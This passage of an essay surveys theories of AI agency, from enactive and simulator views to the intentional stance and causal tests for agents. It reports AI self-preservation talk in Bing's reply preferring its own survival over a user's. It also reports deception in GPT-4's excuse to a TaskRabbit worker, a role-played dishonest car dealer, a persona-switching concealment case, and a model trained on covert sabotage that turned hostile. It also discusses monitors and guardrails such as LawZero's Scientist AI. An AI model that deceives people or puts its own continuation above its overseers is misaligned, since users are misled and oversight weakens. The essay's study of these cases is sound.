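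To act, a system has to be the main source of its interactions with the world, a condition Barandiaran and Almendros call interactional asymmetry. Something can happen to a system and be good for it without being its action. For example, a nurse's care serves a hospital patient's needs, but the patient isn't the one acting.

They think a chatbot fails this condition because it only responds to prompts, but they describe the failure as partial. A model's output feeds back into its input, so the model partly changes its own path, and tools and memory strengthen this effect. They compare GPT with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by with notes and photographs. Leonard is obviously an agent, so keeping memory in outside files can't be what disqualifies a system. In their account, the model differs from Leonard because it lacks a self that needs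 maintaining and goals that come from that self.

The email agent comes closer to meeting this condition than ChatGPT did in 2024. It starts up on a timer and can write to people who weren't expecting to hear from it. Its owner set the timer, but a person woken by an alarm clock is still the source of what they do next. I think the gap on this condition has become small. The other two conditions keep a language model from being an agent on the enactive view, and more memory or better tools wouldn't change that by themselves.

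### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros don't think it is enough to say what language models aren't. They reject the popular description of a model as a "stochastic parrot" that repeats likely words, partly because one could also describe a human brain as a collection of random processes among neurons. They think a system should be judged by how its processes are organised and what those processes can do together.

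Their alternative first separates operations from actions. A machine carries out an operation, such as sorting a list, for a purpose that someone outside the machine defines, whereas whoever performs an action defines its purpose themselves. They call anything that could be done either way, such as answering a letter, a *task*. A language model performs tasks, often very well, by carrying out operations. It is an automaton, which runs without supervision but doesn't set its own norms.

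This automaton works in language, so it can hold a conversation, and they call it a "library-that-talks". It learned from texts that millions of people wrote for their own purposes, such as letters of complaint to get a refund or recipes to help someone make dinner. A model trained on such texts produces writing with the same structure, even though, on this view, it has no purpose of its own. It can also follow commands in ordinary language and write commands for itself or other models, which makes an agent loop possible.

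A chatbot's user supplies some of what seems to come from the machine. People can talk to an absent friend in their heads and imagine the replies. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, but the user still imagines a partner who means them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this partner a phantom, though they think the experience of talking with it is real.

Barandiaran and Almendros are most original on what happens when people and models write together. A notebook extends a writer's memory, but it holds only what the writer puts in it. An autocomplete system that has processed the writer's earlier work suggests the rest of a sentence before the writer has decided how it should go. The writer may accept the suggestion and feel that it is exactly what they meant, which makes it hard to say whether they intended those words or only approved them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this *midtended*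 agency, because it falls between an intention inside the head and an extension outside it.

In midtended agency, the human is still the only agent in the full sense, but the model, unlike a notebook, helps form the intention. This fits poorly with Margaryan's picture, in which a person decides on an outcome and then picks up a tool to reach it. It suggests that AI could weaken human agency without having any of its own.

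Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models with the right additions might already count as autonomous agents, if the term just means an automatic system that completes a series of tasks efficiently. They deny that language models are autonomous agents in the stricter sense of a system that defines and governs itself.

### A threshold that doesn't require life

The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil wanted a definition of agency that wouldn't exclude machines from the start. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), they took human beings and the higher animals as their clear cases of agents and asked what these have in common apart from life and consciousness.

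They answer that some things are *up to* an agent. For example, scratching the couch is up to a cat, but shedding hair isn't. What is up to an agent at any moment depends on three factors. Its *accessible history* is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its *adaptive repertoire* is the set of ways it can interact with the world, which it can enlarge. Its *external environment* offers some opportunities and closes off others. The agent's actions change all three, which affects what it can do next. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, so an octopus might begin a hunt by looking for fish to join.

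Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought two systems from 2023 had part of what this requires. One was Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, where a language model controlled each resident. The residents saved their experiences, drew conclusions from them and planned their days. When the researchers prompted one resident to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and some of those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought the residents fitted their model inside the simulation, but left open whether the same design would work in an open world like ours.

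The other was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built on GPT-4. It could search the web, read documentation, run code and control equipment in a real chemistry laboratory, so it could affect the physical world. But it had a fixed set of four modules and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. To become an agent, a language model would need a lasting history like a Smallville resident's and tools like Coscientist's that it could adapt or add to. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that no language model was an agent yet, but they expected one to fit their model of agency in the foreseeable future, possibly by the time their article came out.

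The OpenClaw agents of 2026 had most of the missing parts: memory files, contact with real people, and instructions that they could rewrite. It is less clear that they formed new goals, since they usually waited for detailed instructions. But the standard for a new goal isn't very high, because it can be a means to an old one. The octopus looks for fish because they help it catch prey. An email agent would be doing something similar if it learned from its records that one colleague answers only in the morning and began scheduling messages for then.

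Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also based their verdict on the fact that people still prescribe what chatbots should learn and how. That remains largely true, but I doubt it's a strong reason. A guide dog is an agent by their definition, even though trainers prescribe most of what it learns. Some current systems probably do cross their threshold, or come so close that it would be odd to insist on the difference. Their 2024 verdict described the systems of the time, so it applies less well to current ones. Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict still applies much better, because they require something that developers haven't been trying to build.

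### Dogs, bacteria and companies

An argument that agency requires certain features has to justify the choice of those features. Bandura's choice is open to challenge because he set out to describe human agency. Machines fall short of his criteria, but so would dogs and babies. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to definitions that require beliefs, desires and intent because taking human agency as the standard excludes most animals as well as machines.

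Margaryan could reply that human agency is the kind that matters when people decide who should be in charge. That is a reasonable position, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in her essay's title. It would show only that AI isn't an agent in the way people are, which Harari doesn't dispute.

The enactive account treats bacteria as model agents, so it doesn't favour human beings, but it excludes language models. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude bacteria because they think a single-celled organism reacts as its kind disposes it to, and not in light of anything it has learned as an individual. They consider individual learning essential to agency and allow that machines could be agents. I don't see how any further fact about bacteria or language models could decide between the two views.

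In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A system can have more or less of each, so they don't have to sort systems into agents and non-agents. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. They note that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and treat this as a limit on the systems' agency, not as proof that they have none. The disadvantage of this approach is that almost everyone in the debate could accept the same profile of a system and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

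Companies are a harder case for the view that agents must be alive. A company signs contracts, pursues profits and changes its strategy when a product fails, and people find it natural to say that the company does these things. The philosopher Christian List has defended the idea that organised groups can be agents in their own right, and has drawn a parallel with AI. Chai and Railton also accept that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. If a company can be an agent without being alive, it seems that a computer system could be one too.

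A humanist can answer that a company has living people in it. Its forethought is that of its managers, and it would do nothing without people. Bandura's theory covers this as collective agency, in which people pool their knowledge and act together. On that reading, the people are the agents, and the company adds only a way of organising them. The email agent is different because it can answer a message when no person is involved. Whether that makes it more or less of an agent than the company depends on whether one cares more about independence or about having minds inside.

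The enactive reply is that a company is more like a living thing than it first appears. It has to bring in money to pay its staff, and it replaces the people who leave. If it fails at this for long enough, it goes bankrupt and ceases to exist. So it maintains itself, in a way, and its existence is precarious, which makes some events good for it and others bad. By these standards, a corner shop is closer to being an agent than the most advanced language model is. The example shows that an agent needn't be a biological organism, but not that it can do without self-maintenance. An AI system that had to earn the money for its own computing time, and that shut down when it couldn't, would begin to resemble the shop.

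### Harm without a self

A system can be dangerous even if it has no self and wants nothing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical of stories about AI with a will to survive, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were "just role-playing".

None of the philosophers discussed here denies this. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on AI tools in ways that reduce their own autonomy and privacy. Barandiaran and Almendros criticise writers who seem to think the risks will go away once everyone understands that these systems are only statistical machines. They note that mistakes can build up when nobody is watching. Their example is a cake recipe carried out with 98% accuracy, which could still end with eggshells in the mixture and the mixture in the fridge. If each step of a 50-step job independently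 has a 98% chance of going right, the whole job has only about a 36% chance.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do think that agency should affect how far people trust AI. If language models were agents like us, they write, people could treat them as trusted participants in society, but while models have only some agent-like qualities, people should keep fail-safes. Keeping fail-safes is sensible, but it is doubtful that being agents like us would be enough to make models trustworthy, since banks still audit their human employees, whose agency nobody questions.

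Barandiaran and Almendros see a danger in the lack of agency itself. Powerful people have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Language automata can take over this work, leaving nobody who can refuse. A machine with norms of its own might refuse too, but it might also revolt, so Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the absence of real agency in today's models could be an intended safety feature. This feature protects people from the machine but not from whoever gives it orders.

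## The view that language models predict text and are not agents until made so

Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also think that a language model has no agency by default. Their reason is that a base model has learned to predict the next token, not that it isn't alive. On this view, the predictor has no stake in what it predicts, although it can write characters who have goals. A developer who gives one of those characters control of an email account has made something much closer to an agent.

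### One model, two letters

Suppose someone gives a base model the opening of a letter from a crime novel. A Dr Voss is writing to the chemist who sells him poison, and he needs a larger dose before his aunt changes her will. In the model's continuation, Voss flatters the chemist, mentions an old debt and tells him to burn the page. The same model is then given the opening of a letter from a night nurse to a patient's daughter. In this continuation, the nurse tells the daughter that her father slept well and is eating again, and that she should get some rest herself.

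The character Voss wants his aunt dead, and the nurse wants the daughter to stop worrying. It would be odd to attribute either aim to the network, which would have continued a letter warning the aunt just as readily. The pseudonymous writer janus made this argument in *Simulators* (2022), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture. In it, janus calls the network a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compares the network to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a swimmer trying to cross a river and a rock on the riverbed.

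The essay's general claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor needn't produce more capable characters, because accurately predicting what a foolish person would write means producing foolish text.

janus points out that the implied author behind a fictional character may want something entirely different from what the character wants. Ambitious villains in novels tend to make a fatal mistake, so the model may well have Voss leave a copy of the letter in his desk, which ruins him but serves the plot. The person who typed the prompt, the only one of the three who actually exists, also has aims, such as finishing a chapter.

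According to janus, saying that the network has the goal of predicting text well leads to false expectations. An agent with that goal should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and resist being switched off. Base training gives a network no reason to do any of this. Developers score each prediction against the word that a person really wrote and don't otherwise use the network's output, so training can't reward the network for changing the world.

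This holds within one round of training, but developers train new models on text that older models have influenced. The essay *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* gives a hypothetical example in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn it from a chatbot, and it spreads to papers and blogs. The next model trains on those, which reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Over many rounds, training could favour computations that make human writing more like the model's own predictions. This is a real gap in janus's argument, though the process needs no planning, since the explanation spreads through people repeating it.

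### What a predictor has to know about the writer

A network without goals of its own still has to keep track of other people's goals, since it can't continue Voss's letter well without working out what he wants. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this in a small experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-authors believe one list of statements, B-authors believe a different list, and O-authors believe everything on both, including the contradictions. Each article has one anonymous author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them.

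An ideal predictor of this encyclopedia would work out who was probably writing:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next | a, text)

Here a stands for a kind of author. The first factor is the probability of that kind of author given the text so far, and the second is the probability that such an author would write the next statement. Andreas gave the model no information about authors, but a simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. That is about the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two lists are equally long and don't overlap. In that case, one O-author in sixteen would draw the first five statements from a single list by chance, and those statements couldn't distinguish that author from one who always draws from that list.

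Andreas could also control the model. When he set its starting state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-statements 89% of the time. Without this intervention, the model had no consistent beliefs. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author and 36% only an O-author. He concludes that the model as a whole clearly isn't an agent, but that it can be made to act like one of these authors.

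Andreas found signs of the same thing in larger models. In one experiment he discusses, researchers asked a model questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. It answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no help with the facts, so they must have changed what sort of person the model was imitating. Andreas was cautious because the models of 2022 often contradicted themselves within a paragraph. Current models do this much less, which makes it more plausible that they track what a writer believes and wants.

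### Role play with real permissions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots, using a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and his co-authors think the chatbot treats its own character the same way, starting with many possible characters and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

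They use this to explain an alarming reply from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of people who want to live, and of science-fiction computers that kill to avoid being switched off, so a chatbot may act like such a character without anything in the network wanting to survive. They say the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense".

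On their account, a chatbot can't literally lie, but it can play a liar, and people can detect this from its behaviour. They imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. To stay in character, the model has to mislead each buyer about a different fact, so someone who plays both buyers can catch it. If the model were making things up, its answers would vary when regenerated, and if it had learned something false, it would give everyone the same wrong answer.

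GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker would count as role play too, but the worker still solved the puzzles. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and that a user who has sent money to a fraudster won't be consoled to hear that the fraudster was only a character. Melanie Mitchell made the same point in comments to Quanta Magazine. Calling the behaviour role play helps explain where it comes from, and perhaps how to prevent it, but doesn't make it less harmful.

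### The assistant as a character

All three of these works are mainly about models that only predict text. The products people use have also gone through post-training, and Shanahan and his co-authors said it was unclear how far their account would still apply after it. The most detailed answer so far is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, says a user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

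The idea helps explain some strange experimental results. When researchers trained a model to put security holes in code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes insecure code on request is being helpful. Other studies found that the network features that become more active in such a "malicious" model also respond to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

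So post-training can give the Assistant traits that nobody chose, which complicates the claim that any goals an AI system has are ones people gave it. The engineers in that experiment supplied the examples, but the hostility came from the network's general knowledge of the kind of people who do such things.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether the network has any agency of its own behind the Assistant character. At one extreme is a popular internet image of the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and all the agency belongs to the character.

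They also imagine an intermediate case, in which a network has learned when to switch characters. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies. Or it could play Alice, who is well informed, for most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Alice and Bob are both honest, but the user is still deceived. In the examples of Voss and the nurse, every goal belonged to a character or a person. Here the system as a whole conceals something, though neither character is trying to.

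Their evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When they gave a post-trained Claude model a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. That counts against the idea of a monster with steady aims of its own. Another test supports that idea. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simple probability puzzle if a coin landed heads, or the task of writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes close to equal probabilities.

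Post-training therefore does more than teach the network to play a character. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

### What reward training changes

The best reason to doubt the simulator view of current products is that janus's argument for it depends on base training never using the network's output. Reward training does use that output, so it selects for whatever earns reward, whether or not a human writer would have done it. The argument about prediction doesn't rule out goals that arise this way.

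Reward training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. Marks and colleagues mention networks that started from random parameters and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. They still expect language models to rely mostly on characters, because a base model can already simulate people who plan and pursue goals, and training probably adapts this ability more easily than it builds a new one. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same set of bones into wings, flippers and hands.

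That is plausible for tasks that resemble things people do in writing. It is less convincing for a system that runs hundreds of factories from sensor readings, which is their own example. Their informal impression is that their model didn't become less useful during 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. The view that a language model only predicts text is therefore well supported for base models and doubtful for the systems that companies sell. We need direct tests to find out whether those systems pursue goals nobody gave them.

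### Is the result a normal agent?

On the simulator view, people can make an agent out of a predictor by giving it a role and running it in a loop. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that this produces an agent in the usual sense. They argue that any agent needs a stable identity, which means that an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings, it remains the same agent during a task and from one session to the next, and it doesn't keep contradicting itself.

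Perrier and Bennett think language models make all of this difficult. The network keeps nothing between calls, its output is partly random, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. It also interacts with the world only through text, so a misleading description can change how it interprets the situation. Memory files help, but Perrier and Bennett regard them as just more text in the prompt, which the model may ignore or misread.

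Suppose, for example, that the email agent's owner keeps its memory files and inbox but replaces Claude with Kimi K2.5, the other model in the OpenClaw study. The new system has a record of every promise the old one made but might treat those promises differently. If the owner instead keeps Claude and deletes the files, the system has the same manner but no record of the promises. It isn't obvious which of these systems, if either, is the same agent as the original.

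People change too, as Perrier and Bennett acknowledge, and companies replace their staff. Perrier and Bennett answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, and that stable legal practices preserve a company's identity. But stable practices could also preserve an AI agent's identity, if its owner kept one account, one set of records and one model. Randomness is also less of a problem than it sounds, because two runs of the email agent may word a reply differently and still both confirm the meeting for Thursday. It would matter if one confirmed the meeting and the other cancelled it. Researchers can measure how often that happens, and Perrier and Bennett want them to do so before and during use. The coin-flip test suggests that post-training makes at least some preferences fairly stable.

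Their argument gives good reasons not to trust such a system as one would trust a colleague, but weaker reasons to deny that it is an agent, because a person who behaves erratically is still an agent.

### Tools that become agents

Researchers were arguing about whether AI had to be an agent long before chatbots. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, expected such an AI to pursue some goal with great power, and worked on making that goal a safe one. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that it had overlooked a simpler option. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the example of Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it. He described the difference in terms of two steps:

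1. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data.
2. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action.

A programmer can make a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought such a tool should be "our default picture" of how advanced AI would work, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

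Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that such tools wouldn't last because their users would push for agents. Branwen argues that people want to reach their destination without having to drive, not just to get excellent directions. Human review also slows programs down. If review takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. Reviewers also add less as programs improve. Branwen says that by about 2007, players in chess tournaments that allowed computer help were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

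Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will beat one limited to a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

AI companies have done more or less what Branwen predicted on economic grounds. They first sold chatbots that answered questions, then connected them to tools, and now sell coding agents such as Codex. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees most leading labs betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

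Early language models gave less support to the argument about learning. They got far by passively predicting a fixed collection of text, which Branwen had considered the inferior method. In a later addition to the essay, Branwen admits to being struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through prediction alone. As with AlphaGo, reward training came after prediction, and it improved the models' skills at programming and mathematics.

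Karnofsky was also right that anyone can still turn an agent loop back into a tool by requiring approval for each step. But he expected a tool to show its reasoning as a list of options with scores. A language model that drafts an email provides no such list, so the person approving the email can't see which alternatives the model passed over.

Karnofsky had also heard the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone who let such a powerful AI act before being very sure of it would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures should stop them. Today's systems are far weaker than the ones he had in mind, but people already give them access to an inbox for convenience. Karnofsky's tool is still a reasonable starting point for designers, but it was wrong as a forecast of what companies would ship.

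### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award, wants to build an AI that stays a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI and proposes using it to speed up research, monitor AI agents, and eventually help build smarter systems safely. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported $30 million in funding at the launch, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put it at $40 million in November 2026. LawZero's board and advisory council include well-known people such as Harari.

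Scientist AI differs from a base model in what it predicts. Given Voss's letter, a base model writes more of it. Scientist AI would treat the letter as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and could estimate the probability that anyone had poisoned the aunt. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the system has to learn the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X is true". Unlike janus, LawZero thinks that imitating people can itself make a system goal-directed, because the system may pick up human drives along with human language, and that rewarding a system for pleasing users makes this worse. It calls the result *implicit agency*.

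The other part of the design addresses how predictions can change what happens. Suppose an AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers panic and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the AI for forecasts that came true after publication, it could learn that frightening forecasts tend to succeed. LawZero wants to reward the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, not for what happens after people hear its answers, a property it calls *consequence invariance*. The 2025 paper also suggests restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

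In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and the training does not encourage this. The argument is a more precise case for safety than anyone has made for an ordinary chatbot, but it depends on a real network meeting the conditions. LawZero was still building the system in November. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He has also said that he hopes to demonstrate the method so that governments, donors or AI labs will pay for training at full scale.

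Even if the predictor works, Branwen's argument applies to whoever uses it. Someone could ask it which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer automatically, and ask again. LawZero plans a version of this for when the wider system has to act. Separate code that people can inspect will carry out the action, and a guardrail will withhold any answer rated too risky. This protects the public only if the owner leaves the guardrail on. According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm if the wrong people used it, and says it will also need strong governance.

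## The view that agency is a pattern in behaviour

Perrier and Bennett doubt that a language model in a loop has a stable enough identity to be an agent. Many computer scientists would call it an agent without asking about its identity. They use the word for any system whose behaviour can be understood as pursuing a goal, whether or not it has a self or experiences trying. Their reasons are mostly practical: someone deciding whether an AI system may send email unsupervised needs to know what it will do, and nobody has a reliable way to check a computer's inner life.

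### Sensors and effectors

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of an agent from the 1990s. The best known comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which counts as an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" with sensors and changing it with effectors (parts such as motors and switches). A thermostat is an agent by this definition, since it has a thermometer and a switch. So is the email agent, which reads an inbox and sends replies. Russell and Norvig meant the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

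Other definitions from the same period are narrower. Pattie Maes described an agent as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals", and Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". But Harari's critics would question the words "tries" and "own".

Also in 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or with people, responds to changes around it, and sometimes takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. A thermostat doesn't communicate or take the initiative, so it probably fails. The email agent does fairly well, though the OpenClaw agents seldom took much initiative. The strong notion adds that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans,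 such as belief and intention. Even the strong notion concerns how engineers think about the system and doesn't require it to feel anything.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing machines in this way. Suppose someone wants to predict a chess program's next move. They could take the *physical stance* and calculate what every current in the computer will do, which would take far too long. They could take the *design stance*, assume that the program works as designed, and follow its code step by step. Or they could assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what a sensible player would do. If its queen is under attack, for example, it will probably move the queen. This method takes a few seconds and is usually right.

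Dennett called the last method the *intentional stance*, which means treating something "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). He didn't think that taking this stance committed anyone to a view about consciousness. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, because the most efficient way to predict them is to assume that they will behave rationally. He thought this was true whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires.

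Harari told Gardels nearly the reverse, that a system isn't AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. For Dennett, a system counts as an agent because people can anticipate what it will do by asking what it wants. The chess program meets both standards, since nobody can easily work out its moves from the code, but a good player can guess many of them.

People also use the intentional stance where it doesn't help. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses experiments in which people saw intentions in simple moving shapes. This tendency is evidence about the observer more than about the shapes. Dennett's standard is stricter, because the description has to produce good predictions, however natural it feels.

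Beliefs and goals are harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. If a dog creeps towards a plate of food when its owner leaves the room, we can infer that it believes nobody is watching, because we already know it wants the food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. In a chat, the model's statements are also its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, no separate behaviour shows which statement it believes, if either. An agent loop helps a little because it provides other actions to compare with the statements. For example, the email agent may say that a message is urgent and then leave it unanswered for a week.

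### Agent or device?

"Useful for prediction" is vague, and researchers have tried to make it exact. Orseau and his co-authors compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows rules that link its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer who starts out undecided between the two can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

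P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the same average for the device explanations.

They tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle could move in four directions. The device explanations covered every rule based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, and the agent explanations covered four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

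| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, at 92% |

The path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable on the agent explanation, since e^(18.16 − 11.31) ≈ 940. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because a simple rule would rarely have reached such an awkward spot. But the result depends on which goals the observer considered. If a triangle had headed straight for an empty corner, no goal on the observer's list would have explained its path.

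Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat could count as either a device or an agent, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that suggests moves, is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" predicts well and is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of numbers. So on this view, a fixed function from inputs to outputs can still count as an agent.

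A language model is also an enormous list of numbers, but it is less obvious what goal we could describe it by instead. The best short description of a base model is probably that it continues a text as the author would, which fits the poisoner's letter and the nurse's letter equally well. If we say that the email agent arranging a meeting is trying to find a time that suits eight people, we can predict much more, including that it will write to anyone who hasn't replied and will probably stop once everyone has agreed.

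### If the world worked differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but nobody would call it an agent. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is different, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

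They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. When the mouse chooses a direction, it has a 75% chance of going that way and a 25% chance of slipping the other way. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

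0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should aim left to end up on the right. If it does, it is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads.

The formal version separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, from the mechanisms that determine them, such as the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. Further tests identify the mouse's goal. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure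 finds the right agents and goals under demanding assumptions, including that the agent always chooses the best available policy and that the experimenter can change each mechanism in a way the agent can learn about.

The test is relevant to the social media algorithms that Harari worries about. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system whose engineers build a model of its users from past data, then train the system to increase the clicks that the model predicts. If people's opinions had responded differently to what they saw, the data would have been different, and so would the recommendations. They conclude that such a system can influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way, not just as a side effect. This gives a fairly exact meaning to Harari's word "deliberately", though whether the word fits a particular company's algorithm depends on how engineers trained it.

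### The thermostat and the language model

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a machine that cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat will switch the machine on and make the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they count most systems trained by reward as agents only together with the training process, because these systems would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them.

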